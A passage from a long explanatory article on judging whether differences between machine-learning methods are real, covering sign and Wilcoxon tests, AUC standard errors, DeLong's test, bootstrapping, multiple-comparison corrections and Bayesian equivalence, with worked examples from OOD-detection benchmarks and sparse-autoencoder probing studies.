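The problem also arises with a typical number of datasets. Suppose A is slightly better than B on each of 12 datasets, and the test on each dataset has a 20% chance of detecting the difference. On average, A would get about two significant wins and ten ties. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, A would have the higher score on about ten of the 12, which is enough for a significant sign test.

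Demšar's argument is about whether one method is better across many datasets. Someone who cares about a single dataset still needs to know whether the difference on that dataset is larger than noise.

### Sixteen dataset pairs and a reversal

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, used pairwise wins to ask whether any popular OOD detector was better than the rest. They compared four:

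- MSP, the usual baseline.
- ODIN, with a fixed temperature and without its change to the pixels, because tuning that change needs OOD images.
- Mahalanobis, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average and allows for how the features vary together.
- POD, their own method, which measures the average distance to 20 training images from each class and uses the smallest of these averages.

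The experiments paired three ID datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), with seven OOD datasets. Removing pairs with the same or heavily overlapping classes left 16. Classifiers were trained once on all the ID training data and once on a tenth of it, and every AUC was averaged over three runs. Each cell in the table below gives the row method's wins over the column method, first with all the data and then with a tenth.

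| Method | Over MSP | Over ODIN | Over Mahalanobis | Over POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | – | 2 / 3 | 2 / 9 | 3 / 3 |
| ODIN | 14 / 13 | – | 4 / 13 | 4 / 13 |
| Mahalanobis | 14 / 7 | 12 / 3 | – | 12 / 6 |
| POD | 13 / 13 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 10 | – |

Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only three with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently better than any other, because none of the win counts was 0 or 16.

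That standard is very strict, and the sign test gives a more mixed picture. With all the data, ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs (p = 0.004). Both results remain significant after a Holm correction for the six comparisons among four methods, so MSP does look worse than these two here, even though it occasionally wins.

The evidence on Mahalanobis and ODIN is less clear. With all the data, Mahalanobis wins 12 out of 16, for a p-value of 0.077. With less data, ODIN wins 13, for a p-value of 0.021. But one of ODIN's four wins with all the data was a tie at 97.0, which Tajwar and colleagues broke by comparing error rates at a fixed threshold. Demšar's rule would drop this single tie, leaving Mahalanobis with 12 wins out of 15 and a p-value of 0.035, so whether the result is significant depends on how one tie is treated.

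The p-values also treat the 16 pairs as independent, although they share three ID datasets and the classifiers trained on them. With SVHN as the ID dataset, Mahalanobis won five pairs by at most 0.8 points and tied the sixth when it had all the data. With a tenth of the data, ODIN won all six by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The six pairs look more like repeated measurements of one small change than six separate findings. If each ID dataset counts once, Mahalanobis wins 3–0 with all the data and ODIN wins 3–0 with a tenth, but neither result is close to significant.

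ODIN's results with less data also show that a method can win often and still fail badly on one dataset. ODIN had the best AUC of the four methods on 12 of the 16 pairs. With house numbers as the OOD data, though, it had the worst AUC on both classifiers, 55.5 for CIFAR-10 and 52.8 for CIFAR-100, barely better than guessing. Mahalanobis scored 89.7 and 82.3. Those two large wins over ODIN nearly cancel ODIN's many small ones, so the mean AUCs over all 16 pairs are 77.8 for ODIN and 77.6 for Mahalanobis.

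### Why the winner can change

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, the table of how features vary together. Mahalanobis has to estimate this matrix from the training images, and a good estimate needs a lot of data. POD doesn't use a covariance matrix, and it went from losing 12–4 to Mahalanobis to winning 10–6, which fits this explanation. But the classifiers also became much worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, so the amount of data for estimating the matrix wasn't the only thing that changed.

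They also repeated the comparison after giving ODIN and Mahalanobis the best settings they found for each dataset pair. Mahalanobis then won 11–5 with all the data and lost 10–6 with a tenth of it. The winner still changed, but neither result is statistically significant.

To explain why the winner can differ between dataset pairs, they made two toy datasets of points on a plane, each with two ID classes and a group of OOD points. They compared two detectors. One uses MSP on a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line, and the other measures the distance to the nearest training point.

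In one toy dataset, the ID classes are two tight clusters and the OOD points lie well beyond one of them. The OOD points are farther from the dividing line than any ID point, so the classifier is more confident about them. MSP has an AUC of 0 because it scores every OOD point as more likely to be ID than any ID point. The distance detector has an AUC of 100 because the OOD points are far from all the training points.

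In the other, the OOD points lie near the dividing line between the classes, where the classifier is unsure, so MSP scores 100. Most ID points are widely spaced on two rings, but a few outliers from one class lie right next to the OOD points. OOD points are therefore often closer to their nearest training point than ordinary ID points are, and the distance detector scores only 32.5.

Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly in both toy datasets, so good classification doesn't prevent these failures. The second failure doesn't affect every distance method, though. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the distances to each class and used the smaller average, as POD does, the AUC rose from 32.5 to 100. The toy datasets show that the winner can depend on the data, but not how often this happens with real images.

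### Counting top places in a recent paper

Denipitiyage and colleagues describe how RankOOD compares with 34 other methods by counting how often it ranks near the top. In the caption to their CIFAR-100 AUC table, they write that RankOOD is in the top four in "three out of five far-OOD detection scenarios". The table has only four far-OOD datasets, and the fifth column is their average.

RankOOD ranks fourth on handwritten digits, third on house numbers, eighth on textures, third on scenes and second on the average. That puts it in the top four on three of four datasets, or in four of five columns if the average is included. The caption seems to count the average in the total but not among the successes, which understates the method's performance.

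Another caption has the same problem. It puts RankOOD in the top five for FPR@95 in "two out of three" near-OOD scenarios on CIFAR-10, but the three columns are two datasets and their average, and RankOOD is in the top five in all of them. Neither caption should count the average as a dataset, because it only repeats information from the other columns.

The captions also use different cut-offs, from the top three to the top five, and this can matter more than the miscounting. For FPR@95 on CIFAR-100, RankOOD is in the top four on four of six OOD datasets. A top-three cut-off would reduce this count to two, and a top-six cut-off would raise it to six.

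A win count is easier to judge when it comes with a fixed cut-off and a full list of datasets. RankOOD's AUC is in the top four on seven of the 17 dataset pairs in the paper: none of the six with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, three of the six with CIFAR-100 and four of the five with ImageNet-200.

The chance baseline is hard to set because it depends on how many methods could realistically reach the top four. If all 35 methods were equally good, a particular method would make the top four on at least three of four datasets 0.5% of the time. If only ten equally good methods could reach the top four, each of them would do so 18% of the time.

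Methods with the same number of outright wins can have very different mean AUCs. Over the 17 pairs, Outlier Exposure, which trains on sample OOD images, has the best AUC on five. RankOOD wins two, both on ImageNet-200 near-OOD data. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, also wins two, both with handwritten digits as the OOD data. RankOOD has the second-highest mean near-OOD AUC of the 35 methods, and MDSEns has the lowest, at 53.69. On three other pairs, MDSEns has an AUC below 50, which is worse than guessing.

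## How large must a difference in AUC be to be more than noise?

At an AUC of around 90, with 9,000 test images of each kind, luck in the choice of images rarely produces a gap of more than 0.7 points between two detectors. With 10 positives and 119 negatives, it can easily produce a gap of 10 points.

AUC varies with the sample of test examples, the training run and the dataset, and changing the dataset can have a much larger effect than retraining the model. Someone choosing between two detectors for one trained classifier and one kind of OOD data only has to allow for variation from the sample of test examples. A claim that one method is better in general also has to hold for new training runs and new datasets.

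### The standard error of one AUC

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample would give. For an AUC of A, written as a fraction, from P positives and M negatives, Hanley and McNeil calculate it as:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (M − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × M) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both can be computed from the scores, but a reader who has only the AUC can approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These approximations assume a particular shape for the score distributions, though Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar standard errors.

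For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 10 positives and 119 negatives, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.07 and 5.03. Dividing their sum by 1,190 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.066.

| | 10 positives, 119 negatives | 9,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 1,190 | 81 million |
| Standard error at an AUC of 0.90 | 0.066 | 0.0024 |
| Independent pairs with the same standard error | 21 | about 16,000 |

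The number of pairs is misleading because each example appears in many of them. If one of the ten positives is unusually hard, it affects 119 pairs. Nearly all the uncertainty in the small test comes from having only ten positives, and even a million negatives would only reduce the standard error to 0.065.

For the small test, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from 0.77 to 1.03, but AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil point out that estimates close to 1 are skewed towards 0.5, especially in small samples, and that an asymmetric interval is then more accurate.

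They also calculated that a study needs 960 positives and 960 negatives for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 90 and 92.5. By the same formula, detecting a difference between 90 and 91 requires about 6,200 of each. These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level and a separate set of examples for each method, whereas OOD researchers normally test all their methods on the same images.

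### Two detectors tested on the same examples

When two detectors score the same images, an unusually hard sample tends to lower both AUCs, and much of the luck cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two AUCs, meaning how closely they would rise and fall together from one sample to another. For two detectors with AUCs near 90 and 9,000 images of each kind, the correlation makes a large difference:

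| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 points | 0.66 points |
| 0.9 | 0.11 points | 0.21 points |
| 0.99 | 0.03 points | 0.07 points |

MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from a statistics software company, points out that treating the AUCs as independent overstates the standard error and can hide a real improvement. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), estimates the correlation between the AUCs from a table that assumes bell-shaped score distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson's *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988) introduced a test that doesn't need this assumption.

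DeLong's test is easy to follow on the eight images used earlier to explain the ROC curve:

1. Give each OOD image the share of ID images that it outscores, with ties counting half. The shares are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.625.
2. Give each ID image the share of OOD images that outscore it. The shares are 0.5, 0.875, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.844, the AUC.
3. Divide the variance of each list by its length and add the results. The square root, 0.15, is the standard error of the AUC.
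4. To compare two detectors, subtract one detector's shares from the other's, image by image, and repeat step 3 on the differences.

Suppose a second detector gives the same scores, except that it raises the lowest OOD image from 0.4 to 0.5. Its AUC rises by 0.031 to 0.875. The shares change for only one OOD image and one ID image, so the standard error of the difference is 0.044. It would be 0.21 if we treated the detectors as if they had seen different images. The improvement is smaller than even the 0.044 standard error, so it could easily be luck. Eight images are also too few for the test to be reliable.

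A paired bootstrap serves the same purpose by simulation and also works for means over several datasets. *TriScore* (2026), which introduces an OOD detector, resamples the ID test images and each OOD set with replacement, using the same resampled images for every method, and recalculates each method's mean AUC over ten OOD sets. It repeats this 500 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences in mean AUC between methods as the interval. Across four networks, TriScore's smallest lead over GEN was 0.44 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.82.

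Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval much. On the ResNet-50 network, TriScore led by 6.57 points, with a paired interval of about ±0.36. Combining the separate intervals for the two AUCs as if they were independent gives about ±0.37, so the two detectors' sampling errors were almost uncorrelated. Pairing helps most with similar detectors, such as MSP and TempScale, which do poorly on many of the same images.

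### Variation between training runs

Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUC of 80.91 ± 0.08 for EBO and 80.90 ± 0.07 for TempScale on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, where ± is the standard deviation over three training runs. Dividing by √3 gives standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04 for the two means, which combine to 0.06 for the difference. EBO's lead of 0.01 is a sixth of that, so it could easily be noise. Before rounding, the lead could have been anything from 0 to 0.02.

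This calculation treats the runs as independent, although both methods scored the same three classifiers. A better comparison would use the difference between the methods on each classifier, but the table gives only means and standard deviations.

Three runs also give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If AUCs are normally distributed across runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one from 0.04 to 0.5. The standard deviation also differs between columns. EBO's is 0.05 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD but 0.92 on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, where it leads TempScale by only 0.24. For OpenGAN, which trains an additional network to recognize OOD inputs, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 far-OOD is 15.51.

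The ± also leaves out variation from the choice of test images, because all three runs use the same ones, so a small ± can make an AUC look much more precise than it is. With 9,000 images of each kind and an AUC of 81, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, four times EBO's ±0.08.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, combines both sources by adding their variances:

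SE² = bootstrap variance + s²/3

Here, s is the standard deviation over three training runs. For EBO on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, variation between training runs would add almost nothing to the 0.3 points of noise from the test images. To compare two training methods, the study adds the variance from a paired bootstrap to the training variance of each method.

Testing against the two sources of noise can also lead to different conclusions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Adding certain harmless examples to the training data lowered one detector's result by 0.071. A bootstrap over the test examples gave an interval that excluded zero, but across five training runs the p-values were 0.13 and 0.125. Chance in the selection of test examples therefore doesn't explain the drop in these five models,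 but another five might not show it.

With five or fewer runs, neither the two-sided sign test nor the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a p-value below 0.05. Even if one method wins every run, the p-value is 0.0625 with five runs and 0.25 with three.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test across datasets

For a claim about datasets in general, Demšar counts each dataset as one observation, however many examples it contains. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. His example is the earlier comparison of C4.5 with and without tuning of its setting m. The table lists the 14 datasets by the size of the change in AUC, with positive values where tuning helped:

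| Dataset | Difference in AUC points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adult | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.6 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.7 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.8 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.9 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +1.7 | 9 |
| Wine | +2.1 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | +2.2 | 11 |
| Cmc | +3.3 | 12 |
| Rheum | +4.7 | 13 |
| Lymphography | +6.3 | 14 |

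Ranking the differences without their signs gives the rank sums reported earlier, 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. Equal differences share a rank, and each method gets the rank of one of the two zero differences. If the methods were equally good, each would get about half the total of 105. The smaller sum, 12, is well below the critical value of 21, and the p-value is about 0.009.

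The sign test gives a p-value of 0.057 on the same data because it uses only the count of 11 wins out of 14. The Wilcoxon test also takes into account that the untuned version's two outright wins were small and that tuning won on the seven datasets with the largest differences. If those two wins had been the largest differences instead, the smaller rank sum would have been 28.5 and the Wilcoxon result would not have been significant, while the sign test's result would have stayed the same.

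Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to the paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. The t-test treats a point of AUC as equally valuable on every dataset, and with fewer than about 30 datasets it also needs normally distributed differences. An unusually large gain on one dataset can also make its result less significant. Here t is 2.85, above the critical value of 2.16. If tuning had improved lymphography by 20 points instead of 6.3, the Wilcoxon result would have been the same. The mean gain would have been larger, but t would have fallen to 1.80 because the differences would have varied much more.

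The Wilcoxon test is also useful when a win count includes trivial wins. EBO beats TempScale in five of the eight columns of the OOD example, but two of those wins are the smallest differences in the set. The rank sums are almost tied, at 19 for EBO and 17 for TempScale. With eight columns, the smaller rank sum would have to be 3 or less for the difference to be significant.

### Correcting for many comparisons

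A p-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence of a real difference when a paper makes many comparisons. Demšar criticizes studies that test all 21 pairs of seven methods and list the significant ones. If the methods were all equally good and the tests were independent, at least one test would come out significant 66% of the time.

Holm's step-by-step procedure, described earlier, keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. Demšar applies it to three comparisons with untuned C4.5, this time using p-values based on average ranks:

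| Version compared with untuned C4.5 | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and cf tuned | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | yes |
| Only m tuned | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | yes |
| Only cf tuned | 0.607 | 0.05 | no |

The simpler Bonferroni correction would use 0.017 for all three and miss the second difference.

A paper that introduces one method only has to correct for comparisons with that method. With 20 rivals, that means 20 tests instead of 210 for all pairs. Even so, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0025 or less for any difference to be significant. With eight datasets, neither the sign test nor the Wilcoxon test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.0078, so a method that wins on all eight can't reach significance if it has more than six rivals. With 20 rivals, it would need at least ten datasets.

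### More training runs don't replace more datasets

Suppose method A beats method B on six of eight datasets, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.29. If a researcher runs the experiment three times, gets the same winners each time, and counts 18 wins out of 24, the p-value falls to 0.02, although the comparison still covers only eight datasets. Demšar allows several observations per dataset only if they are independent, and repeated runs on overlapping data don't meet that condition.

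EBO's mean lead over TempScale across the eight columns is 0.035 points, but its lead in individual columns ranges from −1.25 to +1.91. Treating the columns as independent gives a standard error of 0.38, much larger than the lead itself. More training runs would measure each column more precisely but would leave most of the variation, which comes from real differences between columns. Four times as many columns with the same spread would halve the standard error.

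Averaging over datasets can also make training noise look small. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained a probe on a language model's activations with five random seeds. Scores varied little between seeds on one dataset, and considerably less when averaged over three. The three-dataset average is therefore more repeatable, but it doesn't show how well the probe would do on a fourth dataset.

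### Dataset pairs that share a model

OpenOOD v1.5 has 22 dataset pairs but only four ID datasets. All the pairs for one ID dataset use the same ID test images and the same classifiers, so something unusual about a classifier can affect all of them. Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs had the same problem.

A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole ID datasets, each with all its OOD results. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous rip currents, similarly resamples its 71 test videos instead of individual frames, because models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video.

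TempScale's lead over MSP is a useful example because it looks so secure. Averaging the near and far columns gives these leads:

| ID dataset | TempScale's mean lead over MSP |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.73 |

The mean lead across the four ID datasets is 0.80 points. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to draw four datasets from these with replacement, and the middle 95% of their means run from about 0.3 to 1.4. This interval necessarily excludes zero because all four leads are positive. But the sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 for four wins out of four, compared with 0.008 for the eight columns.

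*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses the same 256-way resampling for four training runs. It says that an interval that excludes zero shows only that those runs agree, not that the result is significant for a wider population.

There may be even fewer than four independent ID datasets. ImageNet-200 is part of ImageNet-1K and uses the same OOD datasets, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images. OpenOOD can show convincingly that TempScale beats MSP on these benchmarks, but it has too few unrelated ID datasets to support a strong statistical claim about new datasets.

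### Testing for practical equivalence

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) argues that machine learning researchers should stop using significance tests. Demšar, a co-author, had recommended such tests in 2006. The paper's main objection is that researchers want to know how likely it is that one method is better, but a p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal.

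They add that two different methods almost never perform exactly the same, so with enough data a test will find even a tiny difference significant. In one of their examples, two classifiers differ by about 0.2 accuracy points on a dataset of hepatitis patients. The p-value is 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, so the difference becomes significant but no more useful.

A non-significant result can mean either that the methods are nearly the same or that there is too little evidence to tell. To distinguish these cases, Benavoli and colleagues define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For accuracy, they suggest one percentage point in either direction. A Bayesian analysis then gives separate probabilities that the first method is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

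Their Bayesian signed-rank test works as follows:

1. Record the difference between the two methods on each dataset, and add one imaginary dataset with a difference of zero as a weak starting assumption.
2. Give the datasets random weights, with a smaller weight on average for the imaginary one.
3. Average the differences for every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and add up the weight of the averages that fall below, inside and above the region of equivalence.
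4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 150,000 times and count how often each of the three outcomes has the most weight.

They compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. Four of the comparisons show how little the Wilcoxon p-value alone reveals:

| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
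| Naive Bayes and AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The decision tree J48 and its modified version, grafted J48, differ significantly, but on most of the datasets the difference is too small to matter. The differences between AODE and hidden naive Bayes and between naive Bayes and J48 are both far from significant. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are very probably equivalent, but naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly aren't. Each of the latter two does better on some datasets, and the evidence doesn't settle which would do better on a new one.

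Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which is more complex but also accounts for the uncertainty of the result on each dataset. The signed-rank version gives AODE a 91% chance of being practically better than J48, but the hierarchical model gives it only 46%, with a 51% chance that the two classifiers are equivalent.

This approach would suit OOD detection well, but researchers would have to choose the region of equivalence before seeing the results. One AUC point may be trivial near 60 and important near 99. EBO and TempScale differ by at most one point in four of the eight columns. EBO leads by more than a point in two others, and TempScale does in the remaining two, so their nearly equal means don't make them equivalent. The Bayesian test also treats each dataset as a separate observation, so it doesn't solve the problem of shared ID datasets.

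### Cross-validating OOD detectors

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) addresses another source of noise, the random split of data into training and test sets. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. This can go wrong for detectors that train on sample OOD images, because the same OOD class can appear in both training and testing.

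DCV-ROOD divides the ID data so that every fold has the same mix of classes, but keeps each OOD class within a single fold. A detector can then be trained on some OOD classes and tested only on new ones. When classes belong to larger groups, such as breeds of dog, it also spreads those groups across the folds so that the OOD test isn't artificially easy.

To check the method, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested eight detectors on 11 dataset pairs, with and without training on OOD images. They used 100 random splits as a reference to identify which pairs of detectors differed significantly, then counted how many of ten DCV-ROOD experiments found the same differences. For AUC at the 5% level, a significant difference in the reference also appeared in an average of 9.2 of the ten experiments. When the reference showed no significant difference between two detectors, an average of 0.9 of the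 ten experiments still found one.

| Measure | Reference differences found, out of 10 | Extra differences found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| AUPR | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy | 8.0 | 1.3 |

These results suggest that a few well-designed splits can replace 100 random ones, with much less computing. But the reference and the experiments use the same 11 dataset pairs, built on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their agreement is weak evidence about other datasets. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues also compared detectors with the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes independent samples and so doesn't take advantage of the detectors being tested on the same data.

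They also compared each detector's results with its own reference results. For AUC, no experiment differed significantly at the 5% level, and they take the small number of differences as support for the method. Benavoli and colleagues' argument implies that this support is weaker than it seems, because a test can miss a difference that matters. Using a region of practical equivalence, such as one AUC point, would show more directly whether DCV-ROOD gives nearly the same results as the 100 splits.

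## When a method wins on only a few datasets, are those wins worth having?

A method that loses on most datasets can still be useful if people can recognize in advance the kind of data on which it wins. They could use it on that data and another method elsewhere. A poor mean AUC, average rank or win count doesn't rule this out.

To test this defence, someone who hasn't seen the test scores has to choose a method for each dataset, once without the new method and once with it. If the new method is useful, the chosen methods' test scores should be higher when it is available. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this test for a new kind of probe on 113 datasets, and the scores didn't go up.

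### Rare wins need accurate choices

Suppose a standard method has an AUC of 80 on each of 100 datasets. A specialist method scores 90 on ten of them and 70 on the rest, so its mean is 72. Picking the better method for each dataset would give a mean of 81, one point more than using the standard method alone.

Each wrong choice loses ten points, though, and the specialist is the wrong choice on nine datasets in ten. If the person choosing is equally likely to be right on every dataset, adding the specialist helps only when they are right more than 90% of the time.

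When the gap is ten points, a reasonably large labelled validation set makes the choice easy. Suppose instead that the specialist wins or loses by only one point, and the difference measured on validation data has a standard deviation of two points. Picking the method with the higher validation AUC then gives the better method 69% of the time, and adding the specialist lowers the mean by about 0.2 points. A cautious user could avoid most of this loss by switching only when the specialist has a clear lead.

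### The best test score rises even when nothing improves

Picking the best test score for each dataset avoids this difficulty but gives a misleading answer. Suppose every method has a true AUC of 80 on every dataset, and each measured AUC includes independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The table compares the average best test AUC with the average test AUC of a method chosen on separate validation data.

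| Equal methods available | Best test AUC | Test AUC of the method chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 80.0 |

If a new method and five existing ones are equally good, the new one will have the best test score on about one dataset in six by chance. On 113 datasets, that makes about 19 wins, with an average lead of 0.6 points. A reader could easily mistake these for datasets that suit the new method. Testing on more datasets doesn't remove the bias, because the best score is too high on average on every dataset.

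One point of noise is realistic for an AUC of 80 measured on about 1,900 test examples split evenly between the classes. Methods tested on the same examples share some of this noise, which reduces the effect. If their AUCs had a correlation of 0.75, the gains in the table would halve.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in language models' answers, highlights an AUC of 91.5, the best of 54 combinations of method, model and subject. Even if all 54 were equally good, the highest measured AUC would on average be about 2.3 standard errors above their true AUC. The 91.5 comes from science questions, where 93% of the answers were hallucinations. The small number of correct answers limits the precision of the AUC, although *HalluScan* treats the many hallucinations as an advantage.

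### Probes with and without sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks were easy, such as spotting the phrase "living room", and others were hard, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B.

An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples to predict the answer from the model's activations at one layer, for the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt. These activations are a list of about 3,500 numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their baseline probes with five standard learning methods, of which logistic regression was usually the best.

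The new probes first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network trained, without labels for the task, to rewrite activations as a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero. The entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for a recognizable concept. The SAEs in this study had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. Building an SAE probe takes three steps:

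1. Run the training examples through the SAE.
2. Average each latent over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences.
3. Train a logistic regression on those latents alone.

Restricting a probe to a few meaningful SAE latents could help when labels are scarce or wrong, because the probe should have less room to fit chance patterns in the data. But an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so an ordinary probe should do better when good data are plentiful.

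### Choosing on validation data

Kantamneni and colleagues call their selection test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline probe with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They then added the SAE probes to the choices and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two test AUCs is the benefit of having SAE probes available.

They held back a fifth of the labelled examples for validation when they had more than 128, and mostly used cross-validation when they had fewer. They couldn't use this procedure where the validation data would be misleading, as with wrong labels or changed inputs, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

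| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | selection | mean AUC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | selection | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | selection | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | direct | no average gain |
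| Changed inputs | eight datasets, some translated | direct | often worse |

Under standard conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. On the other 99 it chose the same baseline as before, so the drop in the mean comes entirely from those 14. These SAE probes scored best on the validation data but, on average, scored worse on the test data than the baselines they replaced.

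In the scarce-data and imbalance tests, the procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. With very few examples, many methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Those choices therefore reflect the tie-breaking rule more than good selection. In a direct comparison without the selection procedure, the best SAE probe still had a lower mean test AUC than the best baseline. SAE probes again gave no overall advantage on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, though they did well on a few datasets.

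The test had some leakage, because Kantamneni and colleagues had used test AUCs under standard conditions to choose which SAEs and how many latents to use. If this had any effect, it should have helped the SAE probes.

A very strong result can depend on a narrow kind of data. One latent detected "living room" with an AUC of about 99 in English, but its AUC was 64 after the text was translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

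### Wins that shrank against stronger baselines

In an earlier blog post, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, reached the opposite conclusion. On more than 60 datasets, their SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, the SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise, on over 60%. The post made the usual argument for rare wins, recommending that practitioners add SAE probes to their toolkit for scarce or badly labelled data.

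Subhash and Josh had counted those wins on test data, and had chosen the SAE partly by how often it beat the baselines there. But they had also picked the best baseline by test AUC, which worked against the SAE probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that the advantage on noisy datasets disappeared when they selected by validation AUC. They couldn't reliably tell which method would be better, so their earlier choices had been "probably correct by chance".

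Another apparent advantage came from using every token in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when each latent's value was its maximum over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their datasets, then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
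|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| maximum over all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| best choice on validation data | best choice on validation data, including an attention probe | 8.7% |

The three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of datasets in the full results, although the text describes a sample of 60. In one task, the probe had to judge whether a New York place name was in Manhattan. The best SAE probe beat the last-token baseline by 80.5 to 78.0, but that win looks less useful beside the 87.2 scored by the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

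The SAE probes also seemed to work well on mislabelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the models' majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE latent beat ordinary logistic regression by a wide margin. Over all the relabelled sentences, though, the two were about equally accurate. The latent must therefore have been less accurate on the sentences whose labels were right, so someone would have to know which labels were wrong to benefit from using it.

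### Replies and later results

Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer of the model for every task, the one where the baselines did best on average. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that this was unfair to SAEs, because when a concept isn't represented clearly at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals, but an SAE probe limited to a few latents can't. The commenter suggested letting the selection procedure choose among layers too. Someone who replied accepted the point but doubted it would make much difference.

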